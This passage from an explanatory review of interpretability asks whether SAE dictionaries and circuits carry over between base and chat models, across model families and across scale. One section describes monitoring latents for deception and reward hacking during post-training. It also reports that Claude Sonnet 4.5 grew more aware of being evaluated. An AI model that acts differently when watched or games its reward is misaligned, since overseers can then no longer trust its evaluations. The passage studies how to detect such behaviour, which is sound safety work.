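Fine-tuning should be an easier case, because the chat model starts from the base model's weights and its activations have the same dimensions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, applied SAEs trained on base models directly to chat models. These are their results for Mistral 7B on ordinary text:

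| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations. The base SAE came close to the chat SAE on this measure, although it needed more latents and explained less variance. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar.

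One of the two failures involved tokens that the table leaves out. These are fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly line breaks and the marker at the start of a text, and their activations are unusually large. Including them reduced the base SAE's explained variance on the chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%. Further training on 5 million tokens raised it to 65.4%, with fewer active latents than the chat SAE, which had been trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

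The other failure was Gemma 1 2B, whose base SAE worked poorly on the chat version. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer*, a LessWrong post, also reports a large decline for Gemma 2B and a much smaller one for Mistral 7B. It adds that some individual Gemma latents may have transferred even though the dictionary as a whole did poorly.

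A base SAE could also reconstruct most of a chat model's activations but have no latent for the refusal features that chat training seems to create, because those features are active on few tokens of ordinary text. Good reconstruction therefore supports reusing the base SAE to study properties the base model already had, but not to find what fine-tuning added.

### One dictionary for several models

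In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues tested whether four base models could share one dictionary. The models have 1 to 2 billion parameters and come from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The dictionary, SharedSAE, has 32,768 latents. Because the models have different tokenizers, the researchers paired activations from matching stretches of text.

As in a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder for the shared latents. During half of training, the models choose the active latents together. If $a_m$ is the list of latent values from model *m*, the SAE adds up the normalised lists

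$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}$$

and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Without the division, Gemma's much larger activations took 93% of the vote. During the other half of training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for everyone, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. Each model's latent values must also reconstruct the activations of the other three.

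When each model was used alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, while a separate SAE for each model explained 83.1%. The median correlation between a shared latent's values in two models was 0.785. It was 0.428 for the separate SAEs, where each latent was matched afterwards to its best counterpart in another model.

As a same-model baseline, Ognev and colleagues also compared two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different random seeds, and found a median best-match correlation of 0.77. Much of the mismatch between SAEs trained separately on different models therefore probably comes from the SAEs rather than from differences between the models.

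But joint training rewards sharing, so the high correlation does not show that the models would share this many features without that reward. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the requirement that each model's latents reconstruct the others' activations. The correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, while each model's reconstruction of its own activations barely changed. Two dictionaries can thus describe the models about equally well but give different estimates of how much the models have in common. SharedSAE does show that a common description is possible with little loss of accuracy.

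Attaching a new model is a harder test, because the dictionary has had no chance to adapt to it. The researchers trained on three of the models, froze the latents and their descriptions, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. Averaged over the four possible choices, the attached model reached 97.9% of the variance explained by its own separate SAE. They then attached three further models to the four-model dictionary:

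| Attached model | Performance relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, which has a partly different architecture | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a fine-tuned model | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B, from another company | 101.0% |

Attaching Qwen3.5 took about an hour on one GPU. The list of latents, the text on which each is active, and their descriptions can be reused, but the new model gets its own direction for every latent.

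Good descriptions carried over fairly well between models. Ognev and colleagues scored how clearly a description picks out text that activates its latent, with 1 as the maximum. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 across all four. But only 17% of latents had such a description, and automatic labelling of separate SAEs was no better. The effects of latents carried over less reliably. A score for how strongly each latent influences the model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A team can therefore use a shared description to decide where to look in a new model, but not to predict the effect of intervening there.

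None of these experiments tests growth in scale, because every model has between 1 and 2 billion parameters. A frozen dictionary could also miss the changes that growth might bring. If a larger model had separate features for Python and C, but the dictionary had only one latent for code, the difference would end up in the reconstruction error, as would any new feature. A natural next experiment would be to attach models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to the frozen dictionary and measure how far the results fall short of those from each model's own SAE. Researchers would then have to examine the part of the activations that the dictionary misses.

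### Circuits whose parts change

A circuit describes how a model computes something, so it might still apply after changes that make a list of directions invalid. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance.

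In one task, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit consists mainly of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the heads called name movers then copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

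The heads that did these jobs changed during training. One head in Pythia 160M began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. In another task, a head that predicted the next item in a sequence stopped doing so late in training, just as a different head took over. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed by measuring how much of each step's effect came from the expected type of head. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. It remained stable once the circuit had formed, and was also high in the larger models. So on this task, the model kept the algorithm but changed which heads carried it out. A monitor attached to one head would have failed, while a procedure for finding whichever heads act as name movers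 would have kept working.

The match between sizes was imperfect because the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used, and larger models tended to have circuits with more components. More important, Tigges and colleagues tested only one family of models, on tasks that even small models can do. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

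Later work gives reason for caution about transferring findings on individual components. Chen and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 Small that makes a later attention head less active. When they transferred it to GPT-2 Medium, it had the same effect on one head but also made another more active. A component can keep its old role and gain a new one, so an intervention that was safe in the small model could have side effects in the large one.

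### Reuse across snapshots in system cards

Some recent system cards, the reports AI companies publish on a model's abilities and safety tests, use features to follow a model through training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses an example from Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. During post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes how a model behaves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of when it was being evaluated. SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also became active more often.

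Such a comparison relies on a latent keeping its meaning from one snapshot to the next. If other latents had gradually taken over some of its cases, its activity would have fallen even if the model's awareness had not. An increase is harder to explain that way and matches the change in the model's behaviour, so the comparison seems a reasonable use of the method.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of internal activations during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic trained its SAE on a single post-training snapshot. *Section 4b* of the notes describes a pipeline that selected latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), then applied them to transcripts sampled periodically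 during post-training.

This could involve two different tests. Running every transcript through the one snapshot would show whether the text contained signs of deception, as that snapshot represents it. Reading the activations of the snapshot that wrote each transcript would test the model's internal state at the time, but only if the latents still worked in that snapshot. In both system cards, the reuse is between stages of one model, so it does not show that a detector from one generation of Claude would work on the next, which may have started from new random weights.

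### Models beyond the tested range

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the most capable ones, so predictions about future models rest partly on theory. A 2019 post by Evan Hubinger describes an influential conjecture by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic. Olah suggested that very simple models are easy to understand, and that somewhat stronger ones are harder because their abstractions are confused. As models approach human ability, their abstractions would become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that, models might develop better abstractions that people lack, which would make them harder to understand again.

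The evidence for this curve is weak. Many features are concentrated in fewer neurons in larger Pythia models, which fits the idea of clearer abstractions. Raters could interpret fewer neurons in the largest SoLU model, and this fits the later part of the curve. But both results could reflect how features are spread over neurons rather than the features themselves, and the SoLU model was well below human ability.

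The Claude Mythos Preview latents count against the most extreme version of the alien stage. *White-Box Interpretability* describes latents for "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", so a very capable model still has some features that people can name. This does not show how many of its features people cannot name, because researchers searched for concepts they were worried about, and such a search cannot find an abstraction that nobody has thought of.

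A fairer test would apply the same procedure to models of many sizes and measure how much of each model's behaviour depends on latents that people can describe accurately. Olah's conjecture predicts that this share would eventually rise and then fall. The test would need the usual checks on dictionary width and SAE retraining. It would also need human judges, because a strong language model might write descriptions that it can use but people can't understand.

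The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward in 2021, is more optimistic about concepts surviving. It starts from the observation that most details of a system don't matter far away from it. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict nearly all its effects on distant objects. If *X* is the full state of the system and *Y* is something far away, a good summary *S(X)* satisfies

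$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid S(X))$$

Wentworth hypothesizes that such summaries are usually much smaller than the system, that they are roughly the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind would learn them. If so, even a very capable model should have something close to our concepts of trees or cars, although a probe trained on an earlier model might not be able to detect them.

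SharedSAE and the transferred directions fit the claim that different systems learn similar summaries, but they are limited evidence for it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human concepts from it even if the physical world did not favour those concepts. Comparisons between language models and vision models are more relevant because pictures are not already divided into words. These comparisons find agreement that is above chance but coarse, which supports shared broad categories better than shared detailed concepts.

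The networks that learned modular addition with different values of *k* are a partial counterexample to Wentworth's hypothesis. They limit how far we can generalise it but do not refute it, because it is about summaries of the physical world, where one choice may be much better than the rest. The political latents in Qwen and Llama suggest another limit. Physics does not determine which political outlook a model should represent with its own direction, so convergence may be weaker for social concepts, including some that matter for safety.

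The natural abstraction hypothesis and Olah's conjecture could both be right, because a highly capable model might keep our concepts and add others we lack. Monitors for familiar properties could then still work, perhaps after retraining, but they would cover a shrinking share of what the model can represent. If alien abstractions replaced ours instead, even a newly trained probe for a familiar property might fail. To help tell these possibilities apart, researchers could train new probes for the same physical, social and technical concepts on each generation of models, using the same number of examples each time.
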